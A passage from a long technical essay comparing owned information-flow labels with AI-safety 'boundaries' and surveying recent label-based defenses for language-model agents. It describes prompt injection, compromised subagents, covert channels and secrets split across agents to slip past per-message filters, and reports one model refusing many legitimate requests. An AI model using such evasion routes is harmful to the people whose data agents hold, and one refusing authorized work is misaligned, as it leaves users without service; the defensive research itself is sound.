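| FLAC | no | yes | yes | worked examples of commitments and credentials |
| FLAFOL | no | no | yes | worked examples of policies |
| 2025 algebra | no | no | no | the Viaduct compiler |

FLAC omits owned principals to keep the presentation simple. But as the FLAM paper had pointed out, labels without owned principals aren't decentralized in Myers and Liskov's sense, because owners no longer control the release of their data.

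Adoption seems to have been limited, and the main uses are research prototypes and worked examples. The same few people did much of the work. Myers helped design FLAM, FLAC and the 2025 algebra, and Arden worked on FLAM, FLAC and FLAFOL.

The original labels remain adequate where links are fixed, or where each owner controls every link that could admit a new reader to its data. Bob's finished tax form, for example, has the label {Bob: Bob}. Only someone who acts for Bob can read it, so another person's delegation can expose it only if Bob has already let that person act for him. Acme is at risk because it shares its data with employees who can choose who acts for them.

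## 2022–2024: agent boundaries compared with owned labels

Owned labels start from an existing list of principals. AI safety researchers who study boundaries start a step earlier, by asking what separates an agent from the rest of the world and how much leaks through. They mainly want to protect people from powerful AI systems, but they intend the definition to cover anything from a cell to a country.

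### Critch's definition

The mathematics comes from Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch, an AI safety researcher, divides the world at each time t into four parts:

- V, the inside of the system, which he calls its viscera.
- A, the active boundary. These are the features that the inside mainly controls, such as a person's speech and movements.
- P, the passive boundary. These are the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what reaches a person's eyes and ears.
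- E, the environment, which is everything else.

Ideally, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Mut(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y tells us about X if we already know Z. His two measures are

Infil = Agg<sub>t</sub> Mut((V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub>); E<sub>t</sub> | (V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>))

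Exfil = Agg<sub>t</sub> Mut((P<sub>t+1</sub>, E<sub>t+1</sub>); V<sub>t</sub> | (A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>)).

Agg combines the values for different times, for example by taking their average or their maximum.

Infiltration is how much knowing the rest of the world would improve our predictions of a person's thoughts and actions a moment later, if we already knew all their current thoughts, actions and perceptions. A flash of light adds nothing, because it reaches the eyes before the brain. But if a device tossed a coin and planted one of two memories directly in the brain, infiltration would be one bit. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Reading someone's thoughts with a scanner counts as exfiltration, but speech does not, because it passes through the active boundary.

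The measured exfiltration depends on the choice of Agg. If a system leaks one bit at only one of a thousand steps, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits. If it leaks a new bit at every step, both are 1 bit, although the system has leaked a thousand bits in total.

Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep this arrangement going. A decision rule takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule ignores E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch expects such systems to be common because those that perpetuate themselves last longer.

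A boundary in this sense is a matter of cause and effect, whereas a label is a constraint that somebody has declared. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's warning that he does not just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm".

### What counts as piercing a boundary

David Dalrymple (davidad), who argued in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that ordinary speech does not pierce a listener's boundary, has worked out how the idea might apply to people. In his account, a boundary is part of a simplified causal model of the world in which, for example, a person's surroundings affect the mind only through the senses. Something pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than the best alternative that has the same parts but lets them influence each other directly.

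According to davidad, enclosing your house in concrete while you are inside probably pierces your boundary, because the usual model of a person assumes that people can walk to nearby streets. If you were already a prisoner there, more concrete would make no difference. Destroying all your food sources almost surely would not pierce it, and withholding a cure while you are dying definitely would not. He concludes that an AI safety plan based on boundaries also needs some positive goals, such as providing clean water. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which an AI runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it and then stops maintaining the machines.

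In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad describes his goal as formalizing rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. An AI system that only guarded people's boundaries could stop harms such as violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Chris Lakin, who prefers the word "membranes", defines a violation as infiltration only. Lakin thinks it would be good to prevent exfiltration too, but is not sure that anyone except the person concerned can reasonably do this. Someone who fears that others can predict them well may try to prevent exfiltration by acting less predictably. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin adds that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that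 person would no longer be sovereign from your point of view.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. The exchange respects Bailey's boundary if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and Bailey decides to open up. Infiltration would presumably still be above zero, so the number of bits alone does not show whether a crossing was acceptable. davidad gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery, which an AI system that protected boundaries too zealously would stop. To avoid this, he would like what he calls boundary protocols, an idea he credits to Critch, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematical details.

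Some critics doubt that any definition of a membrane can work. One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that an enemy could hurt Steve without touching his membrane by creating minds he cares about and making them suffer. Another suspects that every possible definition either leaves easy ways to torture or destroy an agent or covers so much that people have to pierce each other's membranes all the time. In the second case, the commenter argues, safety would depend entirely on a rule about implied consent rather than on the membrane.

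### Finding the agent

To measure leaks from an agent, you have to know which part of the world is the agent. Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. In a network of variables that influence one another, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the rest into two groups. Once you know the values in the blanket, learning the values in one group doesn't help you predict those in the other.

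Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued against this approach in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the variables describe small regions of space at particular times, and the agent is a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket large enough for both jumps also contains empty air, while a smaller one misses part of the grasshopper. Waiting to see which way it jumps does not help, because a Markov blanket is defined by how the variables are statistically related, not by the values they turn out to have. Using one variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it goes, would require the modeler to have already identified the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

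The researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity that separates the inside from the outside, such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin happens to be, and need not be a fixed set of variables in the network. Demski accepted that the original argument had made an unnecessary assumption and added "Unless they're non-causal" to the title. But if the blanket no longer consists of variables in a causal network, it is harder to distinguish inputs from outputs, as Critch needs to do. Wentworth still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but agrees that the simplest version lacks some account of where the agent is.

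In the same discussion, Demski suggests that Critch's boundary is not a Markov blanket, because it only has to separate the two sides approximately. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) extends the idea of partial separation by giving every point in space a value between 0 and 1 for how completely a local blanket separates inside from outside.

Critch's definition also assumes one clock for the whole world, which davidad calls clearly inadequate. He would prefer an ordering that records only which events can influence which others.

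### Membranes in programming

Programmers had used the word "membrane" in a more concrete sense, which Mark Miller explains for object-capability systems in *Robust Composition* (2006). In these systems, the parts of a program, called objects, can interact only by sending messages along references. A reference both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. If two existing objects have no references to each other, one can get a reference to the other only from a third object that has references to both.

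Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use Carol but be able to withdraw that access later. She can give Bob a go-between, called a caretaker, that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. This fails if Carol sends Bob a direct reference to herself. A membrane prevents this by wrapping a caretaker around every reference that passes in either direction, and Alice can switch off all the caretakers together.

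Plain data, such as numbers, passes through a membrane unwrapped. According to a comment in Miller's code, data "provides only irrevocable knowledge", so there is no point in wrapping it. If Bob let WebTax look at his bank account through a membrane, he could cut off its access at any time, but WebTax would keep every balance it had already read, which is the kind of data owned labels were designed for.

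Membranes also don't rule out covert channels, which are unintended ways of passing information. Murray and Lowe (2010), in *Analysing the Information Flow Properties of Object−Capability Patterns*, show how to use an automatic checker to find these channels in programming patterns of this kind. Earlier methods required someone to list all the possible channels first.

Allison Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, connects this tradition to Critch's work. In an object-capability system, an object cannot read or change another object's contents. It can only send a request, which the other object fulfills according to its own logic. Duettmann compares this to consent. She also applies the principle of least authority, under which a request should carry only the rights it needs. For example, you give a courier the parcel but not your house key. She leaves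 open how to extend Critch's definition to protocols such as programming interfaces, spoken consent and an administrator's login.

Lakin's compilation, which also covers Miller's work, splits an agent's boundary into two abilities. Only the agent can observe its own experience and control its own actions, which Lakin likens to read and write privileges. This split is close to the distinction between readers and writers in owned labels.

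### The terms side by side

The comparison from here on is original analysis, except where it credits a point to a named source.

| Owned labels | Agent boundaries | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Agent | Somebody declares a principal, but an observer has to find an agent. |
| Reader policy | Low exfiltration | A policy lists who may learn something. Exfiltration measures what escapes without passing through the agent's actions. |
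| Writer policy | Low infiltration | A lie that arrives through the senses is not infiltration, but a writer policy can exclude the liar. |
| Input and output channels | Passive and active boundary | This is the closest match. |
| Declassification and endorsement | Consent to a crossing | Labels have detailed rules for this, while boundary protocols remain an open problem. |

The concepts paired in the second and third rows cover different routes for information, despite their resemblance. Labels govern what passes through a system's official channels, while Critch's two measures count only what bypasses them. If WebTax sent Bob's tax figures to a newspaper over an ordinary network connection, WebTax's own exfiltration would be zero. If it leaked them through the timing of its calculations instead, its exfiltration would be positive, but Jif's label checking would not detect the leak.

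The same holds for incoming influences, such as the false request time in the embargo example. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* points out that knowing an attacker can hijack you only through your normal inputs doesn't help much.

So the two approaches mostly cover different leaks, and an agent would want both.

### The case for owned labels as a template

Labels have most to offer in deciding which boundary crossings are acceptable, where the boundary literature is least complete. In davidad's example of a surgical patient, the patient would own an integrity policy that keeps other people's influence out of their body, and would consent by endorsing one surgeon's work in one operation. Chong and Myers's rules for endorsement would also require that the surgeon had not influenced the decision to consent, unless the patient already trusted the surgeon to influence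 it.

This arrangement needs no central classifier. An AI system that protected people according to its own idea of harm would resemble a trusted subject in the military models, since everyone would have to rely on its judgment about everyone's boundaries. Under owned policies, it would only have to apply what each person had decided, so the person who bears the consequences of a crossing would also be the one who authorizes it. The overzealous protector would have no grounds to stop the operation, because the body is the patient's and the patient has agreed.

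Owned policies also still apply when other people handle the data. An agent does many useful things by sharing information. If its boundary could only be open or closed, it would have to choose between secrecy and cooperation. With labels, Bob can use WebTax without making that choice.

Ownership also suggests a way to distinguish the virus from the nutrients, by whether the owner accepts the source of each. A patient can state such a policy, but someone else would have to write one for a bacterium.

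Using owned labels to decide which boundary crossings are acceptable has two drawbacks. According to Lakin's compilation, Critch wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences, so that an AI system could respect them without first working out what people want. Owned labels give up much of that advantage, because a policy records exactly what its owner wants. Agents also have a reason to exaggerate the boundaries they declare. One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* warns that "you can get mugged too easily" if you let other agents tell you where their boundaries are.

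### Permission and bits

Labels record who has agreed to a release, but not how much it reveals. Suppose an agent keeps one secret bit for Alice and one for Bob. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent reveals whether they differ, which is their exclusive or (XOR). An observer learns one bit about the pair, because the release narrows four equally likely combinations to two. This is true whether or not Alice and Bob agreed to the release, but the results of the label check and Critch's measure both depend on the circumstances.

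| How the XOR gets out | Who agreed | What the observer learns | Label check | The agent's exfiltration at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a message | Alice and Bob | 1 bit | allows it | 0 bits |
| The agent sends a message | Alice only | 1 bit | forbids it | 0 bits |
| The processor runs warmer when the bits differ | anyone or no one | 1 bit | does not apply | 1 bit |

Neither method measures how much the observer learned in total, which an owner might most want to know. Critch's measure is zero for a message because it conditions on A, and A already contains the XOR by the time the XOR reaches the environment.

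*Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes an earlier result that connects noninterference to mutual information. If one user does not interfere with another, and the other users' inputs are independent of the first user's, the mutual information between what the first does and what the second sees is zero. But noninterference is only a partial link between the two approaches, because it also forbids deliberate disclosure. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) gives the example of an agent who runs a blog and can publish some of her personal information there. Her system violates noninterference, because readers can detect what she does. By Critch's measure, the blog posts cause no exfiltration, since writing them is an action.

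It is possible to put a limit in bits on top of permissions. *L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, gives an example with two of them. One can read a private project but cannot use the network. The other can use the network but cannot read the project, and the two communicate only by mail. Let S be the private data, M all the mail from the first agent, E everything the second agent sends out, and Z the public information. If E depends on S only through M, and M has a fixed length of k bytes, then

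Mut(S; E | Z) ≤ Mut(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

where H(M | Z) is the uncertainty about the mail for someone who knows Z. With 100 bytes of mail, at most 800 bits about the project can escape, however much the second agent sends. The permissions alone do not ensure this, because the agents might also communicate through shared files or the timing of their letters. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit, and its designers list labels that charge for information as future work.

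Calculating Critch's measures in bits also requires a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, which a label check does not need. Two observers who assume different distributions can get different answers for the same agent. His four variables describe the world in full detail, so nobody could compute the measures exactly for a real person.

### After the data has left

Once Bob sends his figures to WebTax, they are part of his environment. What WebTax then does with them adds nothing to Bob's exfiltration, because the measure of exfiltration treats the state of the environment as already known. Miller's membrane also stops applying once the data leaves Bob. Labels continue to apply after that, if Bob can rely on the machines that enforce them.

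One could draw a larger boundary around Bob and WebTax together and measure what escapes it. This would detect some leaks to outsiders, but the boundary would have no single owner and would not protect Bob from WebTax.

Boundaries protect some things that labels cannot. Bob's thoughts, for example, have no label until he types them into a computer. If someone reads them with a brain scanner before then, exfiltration is positive even though no labeled data has moved.

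Neither approach helps Bob when Alice publishes her vote and his vote is correlated with hers. Alice is part of Bob's environment, so her vote was too, even before she announced it. Given the state of that environment, the announcement adds no information about Bob's vote, so his exfiltration is zero.

### Agents are part of the world

In Myers and Liskov's model, principals stand outside the system, so a program can misuse a principal's authority but cannot change the principal. In reality, the programs that handle an agent's data can also affect the agent. If an AI system manipulates a principal, Bob, into approving a release, the labels record a valid declassification by Bob. Robustness rules do not cover this manipulation because they track only what influenced the decision inside the program.

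Researchers working on boundaries take this problem more seriously, but they have not solved it. davidad has two suggestions for preventing psychological harm, including extreme persuasion. One is to stop autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated AI systems of roughly human ability would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The other is a test for deception, but applying it would require a model of what people believe.

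Physical agents are also harder to isolate than programs. *Uphold Voluntarism* observes that perfect digital boundaries are easy to build, whereas enough force can break through any physical wall. A label system can therefore reject a forbidden flow as an error, while a boundary around a person can only keep leaks small.

### Boundaries inside boundaries

A person contains cells and may belong to a family and a nation, all of which have boundaries in Critch's sense. Labels represent groups with the acts-for relation, which concerns power rather than containment. Amy acts for her group, so she can release its data. But a cell is part of a body without having the body's powers, and most citizens cannot release their country's secrets. Myers's separate reader and owner roles would let a citizen read data without being able to release it. Someone still has to declare these links, and the physical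 arrangement of the parts does not determine what they should be.

Boundaries can also overlap. A conversation between Alice and Bob belongs partly to each of them, and perhaps to the couple as a unit. A label on the transcript can include both of their policies and require both to consent to its release, though either can then block it. Critch's definition describes one system at a time and has no comparable rule for combining two.

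Sometimes people have to choose which boundary to protect. A commenter on Lakin and davidad's dialogue gives property rights and the sovereignty of towns as examples, since local law and custom determine where those boundaries lie. The same commenter asks when a fetus gets a boundary, and how much alcohol you can give someone before it counts as a violation. Owned labels also leave such questions open, because somebody has to decide who the principals are and what belongs to each before any owner can write a policy.

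## 2025–2026: owners and labels among language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and outputs either an answer or a request for a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then reads again in full. An agent may handle e-mails, calendars and documents from dozens of people in an afternoon, which raises the problem that Myers and Liskov designed their labels to solve. Several research groups have recently built labels into agents, but most of these labels record who may read the data, not who owns it.

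Many of these groups mainly want to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and the model follows them. They therefore care at least as much about whether data is trustworthy as about who may read it.

### Labels pile up in a model's context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. Anything computed from two sources gets the intersection of their reader sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Unlike Myers and Liskov's labels, the summary's label doesn't record who excluded A.

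Jif's compiler can work out which variables affect a result. With a language model, anything in the context might affect any word of the output, so the output must carry the join of the labels on everything the model has read. Suppose Alice's assistant reads e-mails from 20 people and then drafts a note about lunch to a new colleague. The note takes on the restrictions of all 20 e-mails, even if it uses nothing from them. If each sender owned a policy on their e-mail, all 20 would have to agree before the note could be sent. The e-mails also stay in the conversation, so every later message would need the same consent, and a single conversation can produce this label creep in minutes.

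Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, work out how far it can go. Their labels are pairs (R, t), where R is a set of readers and t is a level of trust. When an agent with the label (R, t) reads data labeled (R′, t′), its own label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Each change to the label removes at least one reader or lowers the level of trust. With 20 possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most 21 times, after which nobody may read what the agent writes. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once the label blocks a message to some recipient, the agent can never unblock it by reading more data.

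One way to slow this down is to estimate which messages influenced an answer and have the model answer again from those alone. Costa and colleagues mention this method but don't use it. Even their stricter rule doesn't guarantee noninterference, because it ignores implicit flows through the agent's choice of tools. They argue that to block these flows, Fides would essentially have to forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

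### Handling data without reading it

The usual remedy is to keep restricted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns data that would tighten the agent's label, Fides stores it in a labeled variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If Alice asks the agent to forward her last three e-mails, the model can put that name in the command without seeing the text. If she wants a summary, the agent passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the summary is stored in another labeled variable.

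This isn't enough when the next step depends on the data. If Alice wants a calendar event when any of the e-mails contains a meeting request, the agent has to learn whether one does. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record in the label that the answer carries only one bit. A tool's policy may then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted data.

Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o, which other models have long since surpassed. The Fides version they tested did not use the restricted answers.

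| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | Fides, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack in the benchmark, but agents completed fewer tasks. Hiding data in variables reversed part of that loss, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Fides completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model. The tests hid data only when it was untrusted, never because of who could read it, so they show little about how protecting many people's secrets would affect task completion.

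In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes short Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any program whose type doesn't fit the policy. For information flow, the system uses an existing library, LIO, whose disjunction category labels specify whose consent is needed to release data. An agent can hand untrusted data to a subagent and get back a sealed result, which it can pass on without reading. Unlike the quarantined model in Fides, the subagent may use tools, as long as its label permits each call.

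On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, four recent models completed 14 to 18 without the label checks and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL, an earlier system that writes its whole program before reading any data, completed 13 to 17 without checks and 4 to 6 with them. The models resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without checks, so Zhou and colleagues ran a harsher test in which compromised subagents always obeyed the attacker. Of the 735 attacks on each model, 114 to 310 succeeded without the checks and none succeeded with them. The agents completed 494 to 558 of the 735 tasks without the checks and 294 to 351 with them.

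APPA lost much less. When a policy would block an action, it looks for a permitted way to carry it out. Suppose a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. Reading the tracker directly would make the agent untrusted and block the update. APPA therefore starts a disposable copy of the agent, which reads the page and may return only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and the name of a component. Only the copy's label tightens, provided that whoever set up the system has decided to trust answers of that form. A compromised copy can still choose a false severity, and a choice from even a short list can leak a little secret information.

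On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multistep office scenarios, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks with three models and let no attacks through. Agents without its checks completed 90% to 92.5%, and 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. With one of the models, completion fell to 56.5% when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the disposable copies, and to 35% when they removed the suggested remedies. Two versions of Fides did far worse on the same scenarios, but they ran with policies that left out several rules Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and outside authorization. APPA's small loss in task completion probably also depends on the scenarios having someone available to authorize exceptions.

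### Memory with an audience

An agent that remembers past conversations can leak private information from them. If Bob tells Alice's assistant something in private, the assistant might use it weeks later in a reply to Carol. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) gives each remembered item an audience made up of the assistant's user and the people and agents present when the assistant recorded it. An item may enter the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to one of its authorized audiences. If the system can't identify someone present, the model gets only public items. The paper's labels descend partly from Myers and Liskov's.

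An item derived from several others gets the intersection of their audiences. Widening an item's audience requires an explicit grant, and the system keeps each grant separate. Suppose Bob's remark has the audience {Alice, Bob}, and a grant adds {Alice, Carol}. The assistant can use the remark with either Bob or Carol, but not in a group with both, because neither audience contains all three. Grants also don't carry over to summaries made from the item. The audience doesn't show which member supplied the fact, so the label alone doesn't determine whose consent a grant should require.

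Liu tested two versions of this memory on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. An ordinary memory, which retrieves whatever looks relevant, put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled, while the audience-bound versions put none into theirs. With room for five items in each context, the audience-bound versions also retrieved on average 97% of the relevant evidence the people present were entitled to, compared with 67% for ordinary memory. They retrieved more because facts about other people no longer took up space. Keeping a separate memory for each conversation was also safe, but retrieved only 74%. Liu had hoped to show that the audience-bound versions led to fewer answers that confused one person with another, but ordinary memory made only 7 such mistakes in nearly 10,000 answers, too few for the planned test.

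Two other benchmarks test shared memory by what agents do with it. GateMem scores usefulness, access control and forgetting together. PiSAs tests whether one user's information reaches another through answers, messages between agents, or memory. Liu notes that GateMem has no authoritative record of who should see each item, which makes it hard to use for testing labels of this kind.

### Contracts for what a message may contain

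Labels limit who can receive data, but an authorized agent may still pass on more than the recipient needs. For example, if a scheduling agent knows that Alice is free on Thursday and has medical appointments on the other days, it should send only "Thursday".

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach a contract to every disclosure between agents. It states the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the disclosure lasts, where the recipient may send it, and whether anyone may store it. In the scheduling example, the contract permits a single time slot, for one turn, with no forwarding and no storage. The application prepares several possible messages, discards those that break the contract or wouldn't let the recipient do its job, and sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. If an agent derives something new from a disclosure, the new contract can only be tighter:

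F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ,

where F is the set of fields, φ the permitted destinations, ℓ the lifetime, and μ is 1 if storage is allowed and 0 if not.

A second version also keeps a running total of estimated risk, because messages that are harmless on their own may together reveal a secret, as the sum of x and y did once p published x. A third version can hand the private calculation to a trusted broker when no message is safe enough. Xu and colleagues ran 200 coordination scenarios on each of three small models, plus 400 cases in which the task required evidence derived from private data. The attacker's gain is how much more accurately the best of five guessing methods identified the private fact when given the agents' internal messages as well as the public result.

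| What agents may pass on | Coordination tasks completed | Attacker's gain | Private-evidence tasks completed | Private-evidence cases with forbidden exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| What one contract allows | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, with a running total | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 64.1% | 2.9% |
| The same, with a broker too | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 80.4% | 1.6% |

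Contracts improved the coordination results, perhaps because small models cope better with short, fixed messages. A version that sent short receipts without contracts also did well, at 52.8%. But when the recipient needed private evidence, contracts lowered results by 18 percentage points. The broker, which handled 42% of those cases, recovered most of that loss. The broker is another component that everyone has to trust, like the bank's totaller.

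The contracts mattered most after delivery. In a test where every method sent the same text, rewriting the message without a contract allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or storing it. With contracts, only 0.4% were allowed, and 99.6% of legitimate messages still arrived.

### Who may make an exception

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of Fides. Any system that blocks messages needs someone who can override it, and in Prudentia that person is the agent's user. The agent can see the labels and policies, plan around them, and ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help, and cut the number of approvals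 by a factor of up to 1.9. The approval count assumes that the user approves every request on the tasks the agent completes.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification because whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the user approves individual messages. A message may also go to people outside the data's reader set without approval if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, such as the user's own instructions.

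Suppose Carol shares a document with Alice and Bob. Under Myers and Liskov's label {Carol: Alice, Bob, Carol}, only Carol can add Dan as a reader. In Prudentia the label is the set {Alice, Bob, Carol}, and Alice can tell her agent to send the document to Dan. She could also have sent it by hand, but the system treats her decision as a valid exception to a restriction that Carol set. This suits Prudentia's purpose of protecting a user from attackers, but it doesn't protect the other people whose data the user's agent holds.

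In APPA, authorities grant exceptions. The system's operator registers each authority in advance and limits what it may approve. Kravchenko and colleagues allow an authority to be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, and one call may need approval from several authorities. An approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged so, unlike Bob's delegation to Rival, it can't give lasting access.

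FlowSeal, presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to ownership. It gives sensitive records ownership labels based on where the data came from, not on what the model classifies as sensitive. The owner is the person the data is about, even when someone else's agent holds it. In one scenario, Jane's agent has Mark's diagnosis and is supposed to get his consent before sharing it with anyone.

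| System | What a label names | Who can allow an exception | The agent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | readers | the user, if the tool's policy allows it | carries people's data |
| Prudentia | readers | the user | carries people's data |
| APPA | readers | authorities registered by the operator | carries people's data |
| Language-Based Agent Control | principals whose consent is needed | code with those principals' privileges | carries people's data |
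| Audience-bound memory | people and agents present | whoever may make a grant | acts for its user, and can be in another agent's audience |
| MNC | recipient and permitted uses | the application or its policy authority | sender or recipient |
| FlowSeal | owner | depends on consent and a model's check of the text | carries people's data |

Language-Based Agent Control could support owners in Myers and Liskov's sense, because the library it reuses has privileges for releasing data. Zhou and colleagues say little about how owners would use these privileges, and the label in their main example names a website that might have influenced the agent. Agents can be audience members or recipients in two of the systems, but neither system gives an agent a policy that only that agent can relax, which it would need to control its own boundary.

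### Leaving the decision to a model

Without labels, the model has to keep track of who may know what. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models do this when one agent serves several users, each a principal with a role, a level of authority and private information. The chat formats they used had only one "user" role, so they had to mark in the text who was speaking.

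In one test, a model controls access to a resource such as a salary database. Simulated users ask it for information, and some falsely claim to have permission. The test scores each model on protecting restricted information and on serving authorized users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protection but only 60.4 for service, because it refused many legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3 for protection and 97.5 for service. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for service. Protection also weakened over longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, whereas a label check gives the same answer in every round.

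When users gave conflicting instructions, the model was supposed to follow the user with more authority. This rule is closer to the military models than to owned labels, since a senior user can overrule a junior one. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. In a third test, the agent had to find a meeting time. GLM-5.3 did best, with a success rate of 80.1% overall, 85.2% when participants disclosed their full availability, and 75% when they disclosed only part. Yang and colleagues take the users' authority as given, and warn that a real system should derive it from explicit policy, such as ownership or consent.

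FlowSeal makes most of the decision outside the conversation. A separate program intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the agent treats the request as sensitive. A fixed rule can't determine whether a paraphrase reveals a diagnosis, so another model compares the protected records with the proposed text. This model isn't given the conversation, and the agent can't skip the check. In Shim and colleagues' tests, at most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one kind of leak fell from 34.7% under an earlier defense to zero under FlowSeal.

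Shim and colleagues prove that data can flow to a less restricted place only through controlled declassification, but that process includes a language model's comparison, which can be wrong. If the model misses a hint, the proof doesn't prevent the leak. An adversary can't address the model directly but can still influence the text it examines. APPA has a similar weakness when a language model serves as the authority, although limits set in advance restrict what a mistaken approval can release.

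### Harmless pieces of a secret

Checking each message separately can also miss a secret that is split between several agents. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an access code. One agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into 1234 and proposes to send the code to someone who isn't allowed to have it. A filter that looks for the full code doesn't find it in either of the first two messages.

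The researchers tested this with protected records split so that each piece would pass such a filter. For the same proposed actions, they checked the pieces either one at a time or together. Checking them separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, and checking them together let through none. Both methods completed 459 of 480 permitted actions, so the joint check didn't work simply by refusing everything.

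This shows how the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. When models wrote the messages, they reassembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, and the joint check blocked all three. But the agents completed only 15 of the 60 permitted actions, because they often failed to put the pieces together or finish the task. When Zhang and colleagues split records among as many agents as possible, the joint check failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available. The system allowed any action it couldn't match to a protected record.

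Owned labels would handle the access code if its owner labeled it before anyone split it. Both halves would inherit the owner's policy, and so would the code that the third agent assembled. The cost is that neither half could go anywhere the code couldn't, even where one half alone would be harmless. If the halves start out public, labels don't help, because

{ } ⊔ { } = { }.

A join keeps its inputs' restrictions, but it can't add one that applies only to the combination. Zhang and colleagues address this by registering each protected record, and who may use it, before the agents start work, so someone has to know in advance which combinations are sensitive. That is feasible for an access code, but much harder for facts that become revealing only when someone notices how they are related.
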